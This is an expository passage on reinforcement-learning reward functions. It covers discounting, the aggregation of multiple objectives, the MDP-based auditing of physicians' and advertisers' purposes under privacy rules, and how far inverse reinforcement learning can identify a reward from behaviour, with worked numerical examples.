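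Pitis's variable discounts do not cause such reversals, because they depend on the walker's state and action, not on how far in the future a reward is. The gardener's plan reverses because the discount rate changes as the date approaches. Waiting for the larger crop is then optimal on day 0 but not on day 10, so whether waiting belongs to an optimal plan for growing peas depends on the day the plan is evaluated.

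Yet a hyperbolic curve can come from uncertainty about risk rather than from a preference. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives it from a constant but unknown chance of the process ending. Suppose the gardener doesn't care when she gets the peas but fears that pigeons will take the crop, and she doesn't know how common pigeons are. For a suitable initial belief, the probability that the crop survives t days is exactly 1/(1 + 0.5t). If the peas are still there on day 10, she has evidence that pigeons are rare. By Bayes' rule, the crop now has a 6/7 chance of surviving two more days, so waiting is worth 14 × 6/7 = 12 kilos, and she keeps to her plan.

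## Whether several purposes fit into one number

People usually act with several purposes in mind, but each reward function so far has represented only one. An auditor can often ignore the others. For example, a physician may stop for coffee between taking an X-ray and making a diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues point out that the privacy rules don't cover coffee and that the break doesn't change the diagnosis. Multiple purposes are harder to model when serving one well means serving another badly.

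### A traveller with two engagements

Their example is a man from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He has time to drive to one event, but he can attend both only by flying. Because flying costs more, driving to an event scores 2, flying to it scores 1 and staying away scores 0. Business and lecturing have separate scores, and a trip to one city adds nothing to the score for the event in the other.

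The traditional way to combine purposes, as Tschantz and colleagues say, is a weighted average of their rewards. If business has weight w and lecturing has weight 1 − w, the plans are worth:

Fly to both: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1

Drive to New York: 2w

Drive to Washington: 2(1 − w)

Driving to New York is worth more than 1 if w is above ½, and driving to Washington is worth more than 1 if w is below ½. If w is exactly ½, all three plans are worth 1.

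| Plan | Business | Lecture | Total, equal weights | Total, w = 0.6 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive to New York | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Drive to Washington | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Tschantz and colleagues write that the traveller decides to fly to both. On their figures, no weighting makes this the only best plan, and equal weights merely allow it as one of three. Discounting makes it worse. With γ = 0.9 and equal weights, flying to New York and then to Washington is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, while driving to either city at once is worth 1. (If the lecture is on a fixed later date, the discount also applies to the drive to Washington, and flying can tie again at slightly different weights.)

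If flying scored 1.5 instead, flying to both events would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.25 and 0.75, without discounting. But the original scores also describe a sensible person who dislikes the cost of flying and still refuses to miss either event. A weighted sum does not represent his preferences. He would choose to fly if he judged each plan by whichever purpose it served less well, or if he rejected every plan that missed an event.

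### Which flight was for which purpose

Suppose he does fly to both, and that the conference and his employer each have an auditor who checks his expenses. Tschantz and colleagues consider a counterfactual test, in which the auditor concludes that an action was for business if the traveller would not have taken it had he cared only about lecturing.

Under the test, the flight to Washington was for business, because a man who cared only about lecturing would have driven there. It was also for the lecture, because a man who cared only about business would not have gone to Washington. The flight to New York was likewise for both purposes.

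If the conference reimburses only flights that are *solely* for the lecture, it can refuse to pay for the flight to Washington. The employer has even less reason to pay for it, since flying to Washington is not a sensible way to reach New York. If the conference instead reimburses any flight that is partly for the lecture, it must also pay for his flight to New York, which Tschantz and colleagues find counterintuitive.

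The test does not distinguish why he went to Washington from why he flew there. He went because of the lecture, and he flew instead of driving because of the meeting. Elsewhere in the same report, Tschantz and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that the purpose was needed to motivate the action and the action is not redundant for the purpose. This gives sensible answers for the traveller. Without the flight to Washington, he would still attend the meeting, so that flight is redundant for business and was only for the lecture. By the same reasoning, the flight to New York was only for the meeting.

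The counterfactual test can also undercount purposes. Suppose a gardener wants to save her lettuces and to empty her rain barrel, and would water the lettuces for either purpose alone. She would still have watered them if she had lacked one of these purposes, so the test cannot show that she watered them for either.

### One purpose after another

Sometimes people choose an action for one purpose, then plan for another purpose taking that choice as fixed. Tschantz and colleagues take this model from Bratman's theory of intention and illustrate it with Yahoo, which had promised not to contact children for marketing. Suppose Yahoo renames games.yahoo.com as fun.yahoo.com because the new name will be easier to market. It then tells the site's users, including children, so that they can update their bookmarks.

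The marketing decision led to the message, but Tschantz and colleagues do not think that Yahoo has broken its promise. Yahoo chose the name for marketing. It sent the message because, after that choice, saying nothing would have made its customer service worse. On their account, an action is for the purpose that the planner is optimising at that stage, even if an earlier purpose created the situation.

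The verdict depends on what Yahoo intended when it chose the name. If Yahoo also wanted the announcement to advertise the site to children, the message was part of the marketing plan and broke the promise.

This model does not explain the traveller's choice to fly. If he plans for the meeting first, he decides to drive to New York and then has to decline the lecture. He chooses to fly only if he considers both events together. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that optimising a combination of purposes is not an accurate model of how people plan. They say that, intuitively, he flew to Washington for the conference, under the constraint that he could still attend the meeting.

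### The argument for weighted sums

The best argument for adding up purposes with weights is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It was about combining the preferences of several people, but it applies equally to the purposes of one person. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) sets out its conditions. The ranking for each purpose and the overall ranking must obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They must also satisfy *Pareto indifference*, which means that if two options are equally good for every purpose, they are equally good overall. If these conditions hold, the overall value is a weighted sum of the values for each purpose, plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation.

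The traveller would object to one consequence of these conditions. Suppose he tosses a coin to decide which city to drive to. His expected score is 1 for business and 1 for lecturing, the same as if he had flown to both. Pareto indifference therefore requires him to find the coin toss as good as the two flights, although the toss guarantees that he misses an event.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the man has a third purpose, attending both events, which the flights serve but the coin toss does not. A bonus for reaching the second event then makes flying the best plan. With equal weights and γ = 0.9, any bonus above about 0.06 is enough, provided the state records whether he has already attended the other event. The third purpose seems a fair description of what he wants. But if a defender may add a purpose whenever a weighted sum gives the wrong answer, we learn little from the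 theorem about how people should combine the purposes they started with.

### Priorities and minimum standards

Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their expected return under each purpose's reward. They prove that a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking as such a rule only if some weighted sum of those rewards also can.

This is because a policy's expected return, as with the two beds, is a sum of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy earns them. If two policies have the same expected return for every purpose, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must also give them equal expected returns. Since the single reward's expected return is also a sum of weighted rewards, and can change only when the expected return for at least one purpose changes, it must be a weighted sum of the purposes' expected returns, plus a constant.

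Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | By the most important purpose, using the next one only to break ties | The purposes that matter all rank policies the same way or in exactly opposite ways |
| Worst case | By the lowest return for any purpose | The same purpose has the lowest return under every policy |
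| Thresholds | By how many purposes reach their minimum | No purpose reaches its minimum under some policies and misses it under others |
| Constraint | By one purpose, once another has reached its minimum | Both purposes rank policies alike, or the minimum never makes a difference |

The last rule resembles the traveller's reasoning. If business must score at least 1, flying to both gives a higher score for the lecture than driving to New York. But Skalse and Abate's rules depend only on expected returns, so the coin toss meets this standard as well as the flights do, even though the traveller wants to be certain of attending the meeting.

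A hospital that puts safety before cost follows a priority order. If it instead gives safety a weight of 1,000 and cost a weight of 1, it will accept any loss of safety smaller than 0.001 to save 1. Raising the weight on safety makes the acceptable loss smaller but never eliminates it, and policies that sometimes choose at random can make losses arbitrarily small. A priority order also violates the continuity axiom, for the same reason as the gardener's refusal to accept any chance of poisoning her neighbour.

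The limitation matters less if there are only finitely many policies to compare. Any two policies that differ in safety then differ by at least some minimum amount, so a large enough weight on safety reproduces the priority order exactly.

In practice, designers may accept a reward that does not always put the main purpose first. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers trained programs that search for information to answer questions. The reward was the score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding relevant material, with both scores between 0 and 1. A fully correct answer therefore always gets more reward than one that scores 0, but a better search can outweigh a difference of less than 0.25 between answer scores. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search gets 0.85, while an answer that scores 0.8 after a search that scores 0 gets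 0.8. To help choose the weight, the researchers tried several values on 3,840 saved runs and measured how often the search bonus reversed the order of two answers.

### The dispute over a single reward

Silver and colleagues claimed that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues agree but reply that weighted combinations leave out some reasonable compromises. Suppose flying scores 0.9 instead of 1. Flying to both events then scores 0.9 for each purpose, and no other plan does at least as well for both. But whatever the weights, one of the drives gets a higher weighted score. Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent keep a separate reward for each purpose and use a utility function to rate each combination of returns.

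This proposal is close to using a single reward, because such a utility function usually produces a single number. Let the traveller's utility be the lower of his two totals. If the state records both totals, the reward for each step can be the change in this utility. Without discounting, his first flight earns 0, because one total is still 0, and his second earns 1. Either drive earns 0, and so does the coin toss, so flying is the best plan. A single reward therefore works, but it needs a larger state. A strict priority order remains an exception.

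Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, and that the value of food relative to water changes with how hungry and thirsty an animal is. This is weak evidence against a single reward, since the state can include hunger and thirst. Their stronger argument is that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, so no single reward signal could combine the two.

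Both sides claim to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases of maximising reward, and expect a general solution to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, in which the number of rewards is one. Silver and colleagues also suggest that an agent trained on a single reward could learn to balance several objectives by itself. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think it more practical to design the agent to do so from the start.

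Much of their case is practical. An agent that has learned the returns for each purpose separately can adjust almost immediately when its owners change their priorities, whereas one that has seen only the total has no basis for adapting. People investigating a mistake can also use separate returns to see which purpose the agent sacrificed and what a different trade-off would have led to, while a single total shows only that the chosen action had the highest expected reward. These are good reasons to keep the returns separate, even where a single number could represent the right trade-off.

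### Purposes with different discount factors

Pitis examines what happens when purposes differ in how quickly their rewards lose value. His example is a person who chooses every day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly in the present. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives:

| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
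|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, so they put off work again. If they do this every day, they end up following the worst plan in the table.

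Neither purpose would cause this procrastination alone, since each has a constant discount factor. Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose the overall ranking obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, gives every purpose some influence, and ranks future plans the same way before and after each action. Then all the purposes must have the same discount factor. To see why, take two plans that are equally good for play. The overall ranking of them depends only on work, so it must discount as work does. By the same argument, applied to two plans that are equally good for work, it must also discount as play does. It can't do both if the two discount factors differ.

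He solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, he multiplies the weight of each purpose by its own discount factor, so after one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person starts work. This adds only one number to the state for each purpose. The same method could handle pain and hunger, so a difference in timing does not rule out a single reward if the state can include these numbers.

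The drawback is that the first day's preferences then govern every later day. Pitis finds this especially troubling when the later days belong to future generations, and suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade. In one of his calculations, the person gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. If the old preferences fade slowly, the person plays once, works for 50 days and then adopts the new pattern. This is worth 3.198 by the first day's preferences, compared with 3.200 for never changing.

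Some conflicts of this kind may be only apparent. If γ represents only the chance that the process will end, it should be the same for work and play. Pitis leaves open whether there is an objective time preference that should apply to every purpose.

### Values that cannot be compared

To combine purposes in a weighted sum, a person must be able to say how much of one is worth giving up for another. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and note that happiness and justice might not be comparable. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. The completeness axiom nevertheless requires a person to prefer one of any two options or find them equally good. The economist Robert Aumann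 criticised the axiom in 1962 as too demanding.

Preferences can satisfy completeness without a common unit of value, because von Neumann and Morgenstern start with a ranking and derive the numbers from it. Someone who can always choose confidently between the beach and breakfast satisfies the axiom, even if she cannot say what the better option has more of. She would violate it only if she had no ranking of the two.

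Slightly improving one of two options can show whether a person finds them equally good or has no ranking of them. Suppose the traveller has no preference between driving to New York and driving to Washington. If he found them equally good, raising the score of the New York meeting from 2 to 2.1 would make him prefer New York. If he still has no preference, he did not find them equally good, and no single weighting represents his attitude.

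A range of weights can represent this lack of preference. Suppose he prefers one plan to another only if it is better for every w from 0.4 to 0.6. At w = 0.4, the improved trip to New York is worth 0.84 and the trip to Washington 1.2. At w = 0.6, they are worth 1.26 and 0.8. He therefore prefers neither, and would prefer New York only if the meeting scored more than 3. This fits a result by Miura, cited by Abel and colleagues, that several Markov rewards together can express more than a single reward can.

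Even if he has to choose, his choice may not show which trip he prefers, because he might pick New York today and Washington next year without having changed his mind. The same problem can arise within a single purpose named in a privacy rule. Treatment may involve both prolonging a patient's life and reducing pain, and a conscientious physician may be unable to rank two plans that differ in these respects. An auditor whose reward function sets a fixed trade-off between longer life and less pain could then conclude that a plan was not for treatment, even though the physician had no other purpose.

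## What a record of behaviour can prove about purpose

On the planning account, the purpose of a referral depends on what the physician was planning, but the hospital's auditor has only a log of the physician's actions. Tschantz and colleagues found that the auditor can sometimes use the log to rule out a purpose, but that confirming one is practically impossible.

### Comparing the log with what a planner would do

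The auditor takes a model of the hospital and a reward function for one purpose, such as treatment, and lists every behaviour that an optimal policy with no redundant actions could produce.

The auditor also lists the behaviours that could have produced the log. If the log is complete, there is only one. Suppose instead that the hospital's computer records that the physician took an X-ray, sent the record to his own practice and made a diagnosis, but not whether the X-ray was clear. Two behaviours then fit the log, one with a needless referral and one with a necessary one.

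If the two lists have nothing in common, the physician was not planning for treatment. If they overlap, he may have been, or he may have had another purpose that called for the same actions. The log without the X-ray result therefore doesn't prove whether he was planning for treatment, because a necessary referral is on both lists.

Tschantz and colleagues think this limitation matters little, because a physician who passes the audit is at worst "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". This is reassuring if the rule exists to protect patients, who get the same care either way, but less so if it exists to stop physicians profiting from their referrals.

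What an audit can establish also depends on the kind of rule:

| Rule | The lists have nothing in common | The lists overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment (exclusivity rule) | He broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit (prohibitive rule) | He obeyed the rule | Inconclusive |

To check the prohibitive rule, the auditor compares the log with what someone planning for profit would do. An audit can thus prove that a physician broke an exclusivity rule but not that he obeyed it. With a prohibitive rule, it can prove only that he obeyed it.

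A hospital with both rules can limit its investigations to referrals that are consistent with seeking profit but not with treating the patient. Tschantz and colleagues advise against pursuing referrals consistent with both purposes, because the physician can always say he was treating the patient. They call this "tenable deniability".

### Checking one action at a time

Listing every optimal behaviour could take a very long time, so Tschantz and colleagues wrote an algorithm, AUDIT, that goes through the log action by action. It first rejects any log that is impossible in the model, including one that shows different actions in the same state, since a policy always takes the same action in a given state. It then calculates the optimal value of every state and makes two checks on each action.

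One check is whether the action is optimal, meaning its value equals the optimal value of the state. The other is the redundancy test described earlier, which any action except "stop" fails if its value is 0 or less. If any action fails either check, the log does not fit the purpose. Tschantz and colleagues prove that these checks give the same answer as comparing the complete lists.

The algorithm that Tschantz and colleagues published in 2011 also checks for redundancy and optimality, but its optimality check contains a mistake. It calculates the value of each state twice, once with a free choice of actions and once with the logged actions fixed, and reports a violation only if the two values differ in *every* state. A needless referral lowers the value of the state with a clear X-ray but not the value of the state with an unclear one, so the check would miss it. The 2012 version checks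 each action separately and detects the referral.

For large models, the program can only approximate the values. To avoid false accusations, it reports a violation only if the highest possible value of the logged action is below the lowest possible value of the best action. Each value can be off by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), where ε is the size of improvement at which the program stops refining its estimates.

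With ε = 0.01, the possible error is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99. A needless referral lowers the value of a clear X-ray by 1.2 at γ = 0.9, which is enough for the program to detect. At γ = 0.99 it lowers the value by only 0.12, and the program would miss it unless the auditor reduced ε to about 0.0003.

### A needless referral and a necessary one

Tschantz and colleagues apply the method to two complete logs. In both, the physician takes an X-ray, sends the record to his practice, makes a diagnosis and stops. The X-ray is clear in one log and unclear in the other. With treatment as the purpose and γ = 0.9, the checks give these results:

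| Action | Value of the action | Best value in that state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the X-ray | 10.50 | 10.50 | Passes |
| Send a clear X-ray | 10.80 | 12 | Fails |
| Send an unclear X-ray | 8.64 | 8.64 | Passes |
| Make the diagnosis | 12 | 12 | Passes |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | Passes |

The physician who sent a clear X-ray broke the rule that referrals must be for treatment only. The log with the unclear X-ray is inconclusive. It is consistent with treatment, but the physician also owns the practice and may have wanted the fee.

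### Whether profit calls for the same policy

Tschantz and colleagues model the profit motive by giving every referral a reward of 9, whether or not the X-ray is clear, and everything else a reward of 0. They claim that referring only unclear X-rays is the optimal policy for profit as well as for treatment. If so, even knowing the physician's complete policy would not reveal which of the two was his purpose.

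The claim is wrong, although the 2012 paper repeats it unchanged. Referring a clear X-ray earns 9, while diagnosing it immediately earns nothing, so a physician who cared only about profit would refer every patient. From the start, referring every patient is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in profit, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.81 for the sensible policy.

The two purposes call for different actions when the X-ray is clear, but the inconclusive log contains no clear X-rays. The auditor could therefore look at the physician's other patients. Nine in ten have clear X-rays, so the chance that three patients in a row have unclear ones is 1 in 1,000. If the physician diagnoses the clear cases himself, he is not maximising profit as this reward function defines it. He may still welcome the fees, or avoid needless referrals because he expects an audit.

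Another flaw in the profit reward is that it gives nothing for making a diagnosis after the referral, so a physician interested only in fees would stop once he had sent the record. AUDIT would therefore reject both logs at the diagnosis, and the auditor would conclude that the physician had obeyed the rule against acting for profit. The auditor would reach this conclusion even if the physician had referred a patient with a clear X-ray, just because he later made a diagnosis. The auditor can avoid the mistake by checking the log only as far as the referral.

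A different payment scheme would make the sensible policy the most profitable. Suppose an insurer pays 9 for a referral only if the X-ray is unclear, and the hospital pays 1 for each diagnosis. With a clear X-ray, the physician earns 1 by diagnosing immediately and a discounted 0.9 by referring first. With an unclear one, a referral is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 9.72. The greedy physician and the devoted one would then act alike in every state, so we could not tell them apart however many cases we observed.

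### Using the audit before anyone acts

An audit can also help people find out in advance whether a rule permits an action. Tschantz and colleagues used AUDIT this way to study whether a physician may read the record of someone who is not yet a patient. They ran it on invented logs for 33 versions of the model. In each version, they varied the benefit of reading a record until they found the point at which AUDIT stopped rejecting it. This took 10 to 12 runs per version.

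The factor of about 9,700 given earlier comes from these runs. Nobody has acted yet, so no physician's motives are in doubt. Human planning errors don't matter either, since a computer works out the plan.

Even this simple model was slow to solve. When the physician remembered two actions, the model had 1,088 states and each run took up to 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three actions, it had 16,250 states and a run took between 4 and 70 minutes. With four, it would have 287,712 states by the paper's formula.

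### Whether someone used a piece of information

Some privacy rules restrict how information is used, and a log may not show this. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) gives the example of an advertising network that promises not to use visitors' gender for marketing. The network may look up a visitor in its database for some other reason and receive the gender as part of the record. The log shows that the network received the gender, but not whether the network used it.

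To represent what the network knows, they use a *partially observable* MDP. In this model, the agent cannot see the state directly. It assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. The network can show each visitor one of three advertisements, with these rewards:

| Advertisement | Reward if the visitor is a woman | Reward if the visitor is a man |
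|---|---|---|
| Ad 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Ad 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Ad 3 | 3 | 9 |

Looking up a visitor takes one step and earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If women and men are equally likely, ad 2 is worth 7 without a lookup and each of the other two is worth 6. If the database always contains the visitor's gender, looking it up and choosing the matching ad is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so a network free to use gender would look it up.

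To find out what the network would do if it ignored gender, the auditor treats observations that differ only in gender as the same and solves the model again. The lookup now provides no useful information and only causes a delay, which reduces the value of ad 2 to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The optimal plan is therefore to show ad 2 to everyone immediately. A log in which the network looks up a woman and then shows her ad 1 does not fit this plan.

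The auditor also has to decide what counts as information about gender. Some database entries may be blank, and a blank may itself be a clue. If three quarters of the visitors with blank entries are women, ad 1 is worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5 for these visitors, which is more than ad 2. The network is allowed to show them ad 1 if the rule only forbids distinguishing "female" from "male", but not if the rule also requires treating a blank entry like any other.

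Tschantz and colleagues offer two definitions of obeying such a rule, which resemble the causal and interpretive views of purpose. The *cognitive* definition requires the network to choose its plan by optimising the model that ignores gender. The *behaviourist* definition requires only that its behaviour match such a plan. A network that shows everyone ad 2 because the advertiser pays it a kickback meets the behaviourist definition but not the cognitive one.

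An audit can test only the behaviourist definition. If the auditor can solve the model exactly, a log that passes the audit proves that the network obeyed the rule in the behaviourist sense. But for some partially observable models, no algorithm can find the exact solution.

A network can also meet the behaviourist definition while using gender for something other than marketing. Suppose ad 2 comes in two equally effective versions, and the network has to look up every visitor before showing an ad. It could show one version to women and the other to men. Each visitor's log would fit an optimal plan, but anyone who saw the ad and knew which version went to which gender would learn the visitor's gender. Tschantz and colleagues argue that the network is not using gender for marketing, because choosing the version by gender does not make the ads more effective. The network must have some other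 purpose, such as passing the information to another company.

An auditor could expose the code by comparing the ads that women and men receive. The auditor could prevent it by requiring the network to choose a version before looking up the visitor. Making the lookup optional and costly would also work, because someone planning only for marketing would then look up a visitor only if the information was likely to improve the choice of ad.

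### When people plan badly

The audits assume that anyone with a given purpose plans for it perfectly. In the 2013 report, Tschantz and colleagues list four possible explanations for a log that fails an audit. The agent may have had another purpose, used forbidden information, relied on a different model of the environment or failed to find the best plan. Someone who obeyed the rule could still fail for either of the last two reasons. A failed audit therefore rules out perfect planning for the purpose using the auditor's model of the environment, but not the purpose itself.

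Tschantz and colleagues warned in 2011 that holding people to this standard would cause errors in both directions. Under an exclusivity rule, an honest physician who misjudges the benefit of a referral comes under investigation. They describe it as a "pleasing side-effect" that such investigations show people where they could plan better, but the investigations also put the physician under suspicion of breaking federal privacy law.

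An audit enforcing a prohibitive rule can miss a violator who plans badly. Suppose a physician makes referrals for profit but forgets to refer half the patients with clear X-rays. His policy does not maximise profit, so the audit wrongly concludes that he was not acting for profit. Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating anyone whose actions fit no allowed purpose but serve the prohibited one to some degree. This would flag the physician for investigation, because his needless referrals do not fit the purpose of treatment and still earn him an average of 4.5 for each clear X-ray.

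The auditor could instead estimate how probable each purpose is. Tschantz and colleagues compare their method with work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who use a similar model to find the most likely explanation of someone's actions. Such methods can give a purpose some probability even when the actions are not optimal for it.

For example, suppose physicians choose each action with probability proportional to exp(value), the formula behind the goal-directedness score with β = 1. After a clear X-ray, a physician planning for treatment would make a needless referral with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 0.23, while one planning for profit would almost always make it. A needless referral is therefore about 4 times as likely from the profit-seeker, and three in a row are about 80 times as likely.

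These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but an honest physician who wrongly believes that clear X-rays need a second reading would refer all three patients. The auditor's conclusion also depends on how often physicians make mistakes and how many of them are motivated by profit, neither of which is in the log.

Because purposes are so hard to prove, Tschantz and colleagues defend rules against conflicts of interest, which an auditor can enforce without knowing anyone's purpose. They suggest that purpose may be more useful as a guide to writing such rules than as something to audit. For example, a hospital could forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. But if no other practice offered the physician's technique, a ban on these referrals would reduce the share of patients who get a diagnosis from 98% to 90%.

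## How many purposes fit the same optimal policy

An auditor starts with a purpose named in a rule, such as treatment, and checks it against a log. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer isn't given a purpose and tries to infer a reward function from behaviour alone. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is very large, even if the observer knows the complete policy and all the transition probabilities.

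The set of reward functions that fit an optimal policy always includes the one that gives 0 for everything, as Mario Martin notes in his lecture slides on the method. Every policy then has a value of 0, so all are optimal. A gardener with this reward function wants nothing, and watering at every step suits her as well as anything else. Martin's slides also describe a rule of thumb that avoids this answer by choosing the reward function with the largest gap between the best action and the second best. The rule favours a more useful answer, but the behaviour doesn't show that this answer is the true one.

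Rescaling makes no difference either. When moist and dry steps scored 5 and 3 instead of 1 and 0, "always water" was still optimal.

Other reward functions in the set describe different purposes. "Always water" is optimal for the gardener who wants a moist bed and for one who wants to empty her rain barrel. It is also optimal for a gardener who hates watering, with a reward of −5 each time, but is fined 10 whenever she skips it.

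### Potential shaping

Some reward functions look like different purposes but rank all policies in the same order. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to construct them. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its *potential*. Then, for every step from a state s to a state s′, add this to the reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a course of events s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions to the return are:

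[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and every later potential cancels in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The value of every policy from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

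The garden bed has two states, so two potentials are enough. With γ = 0.9, here are the rewards before and after shaping with two different choices of Φ:

| Step | Original reward | Φ(moist) = 2, Φ(dry) = 0 | Φ(moist) = 10, Φ(dry) = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moist bed stays moist | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moist bed dries out | 1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Dry bed becomes moist | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Dry bed stays dry | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

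With potentials of 2 for a moist bed and 0 for a dry one, the gardener seems to enjoy rescuing a dry bed more than keeping a moist one. But she has no reason to let the bed dry out, because she would lose more when it dried than she would gain later by rescuing it. "Always water" is now worth 8 from a moist bed and 9 from a dry one, compared with 10 and 9 before. The values have fallen by 2 and 0, which are the potentials of the two states.

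Suppose a designer had added a bonus of 2 for each rescue to the original reward, with no matching loss. Watering only when dry would then be worth about 13.1 from a moist bed, compared with 10 for always watering, so the gardener would let the bed dry out on purpose. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known faults in reward design to additions that do not come from a potential. They also prove that potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes that are safe in every environment. Any other change could make a bad policy optimal, and the designer would need to know more about the environment to rule that out.

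### What different kinds of evidence leave open

How much an observer can learn depends on the kind of data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds. Some of their results are:

| What the observer learns | What remains unknown about the reward function |
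|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | The value of each state, and how much worse the other actions are |
| How often an agent with a known kind of noise takes each action | Potential shaping, and how reward is spread over possible next states |
| A person's ranking of all gambles over complete courses of events | Scale, shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps that never arise |
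| A person's noisy choices between stretches of events of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Knowing only the optimal actions narrows down the reward function least. We can construct a reward function that fits them by choosing any number for the value of each state, setting the rewards of the optimal actions so that the Bellman equation gives those values, and making the reward of every other action low enough. In the garden, the two rewards for watering can be any numbers as long as waiting earns little enough, so the set of reward functions that fit includes the one for the gardener who fears a fine.

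An observer can learn more from a gardener who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value), as the physicians did in the auditing example. Waiting once is worth 0.45 less than watering when the bed is moist, and 0.9 less when it is dry. She will therefore wait on about 39% of moist days and 29% of dry ones, and an observer can calculate the two gaps from these percentages. A perfect gardener never waits, so an observer learns only that waiting is worse. For the same reason, an observer can learn more from noisy choices between stretches of events than from perfectly reliable ones. If she always prefers one moist day to nothing, the observer knows only that the day's reward is above 0, but if she prefers it 73% of the time, the observer can calculate that the reward is 1. Skalse and colleagues warn, however, that such inferences depend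 heavily on the noise having exactly the form that the observer assumes.

The other ambiguity in the noisy agent's behaviour is how reward depends on the next state. In the last column of the shaping table, waiting with a moist bed earns 0 if the bed stays moist and −0.9 if it dries out. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5, so replacing both rewards with their average, −0.45, leaves the value of every policy unchanged. Averaging the other rewards in the same way gives a reward function that doesn't depend on the next state. Watering earns 0, waiting with a moist bed earns −0.45, and waiting with a dry one earns −0.9. In this garden, a pure dislike of waiting therefore gives the same ranking of all policies as the wish for moist soil.

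If the gardener moves to a plot where the soil stays moist only when nobody waters it, the two purposes call for opposite actions. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that even an observer who knows the value of every action in one environment may be unable to infer anything about the reward for an action whose effects are different in another. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. An observer who knew that the gardener cared only about the present state and her own action would not face this problem, but could not have learned that from her behaviour.

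None of this matters to someone who only wants to compute a good policy for the same garden, since all the remaining reward functions give the right policy there. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are good enough for this, except reliable choices between courses of events when none of the choices involve gambles. Those choices show the order of the outcomes but not how much risk a better one is worth, and computing a good policy in an environment with chance events requires both.

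### Watching the same agent elsewhere

A second environment can therefore rule out purposes that the first could not. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from changes to the reward function, such as rescaling, that never affect what an agent should do. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when the observed behaviour is optimal for several reward functions that would make different behaviour optimal in other environments. They argue that representational ambiguity is unavoidable but superficial, and prove that a few well-chosen environments can eliminate experimental ambiguity.

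The three gardeners who always water are an example of experimental ambiguity. On the plot where watering dries the soil, the one who wants a moist bed will stop. If somebody connects the hose to the mains instead of the barrel, the one who wants to empty her barrel will stop. The one who fears the fine will keep watering in both cases.

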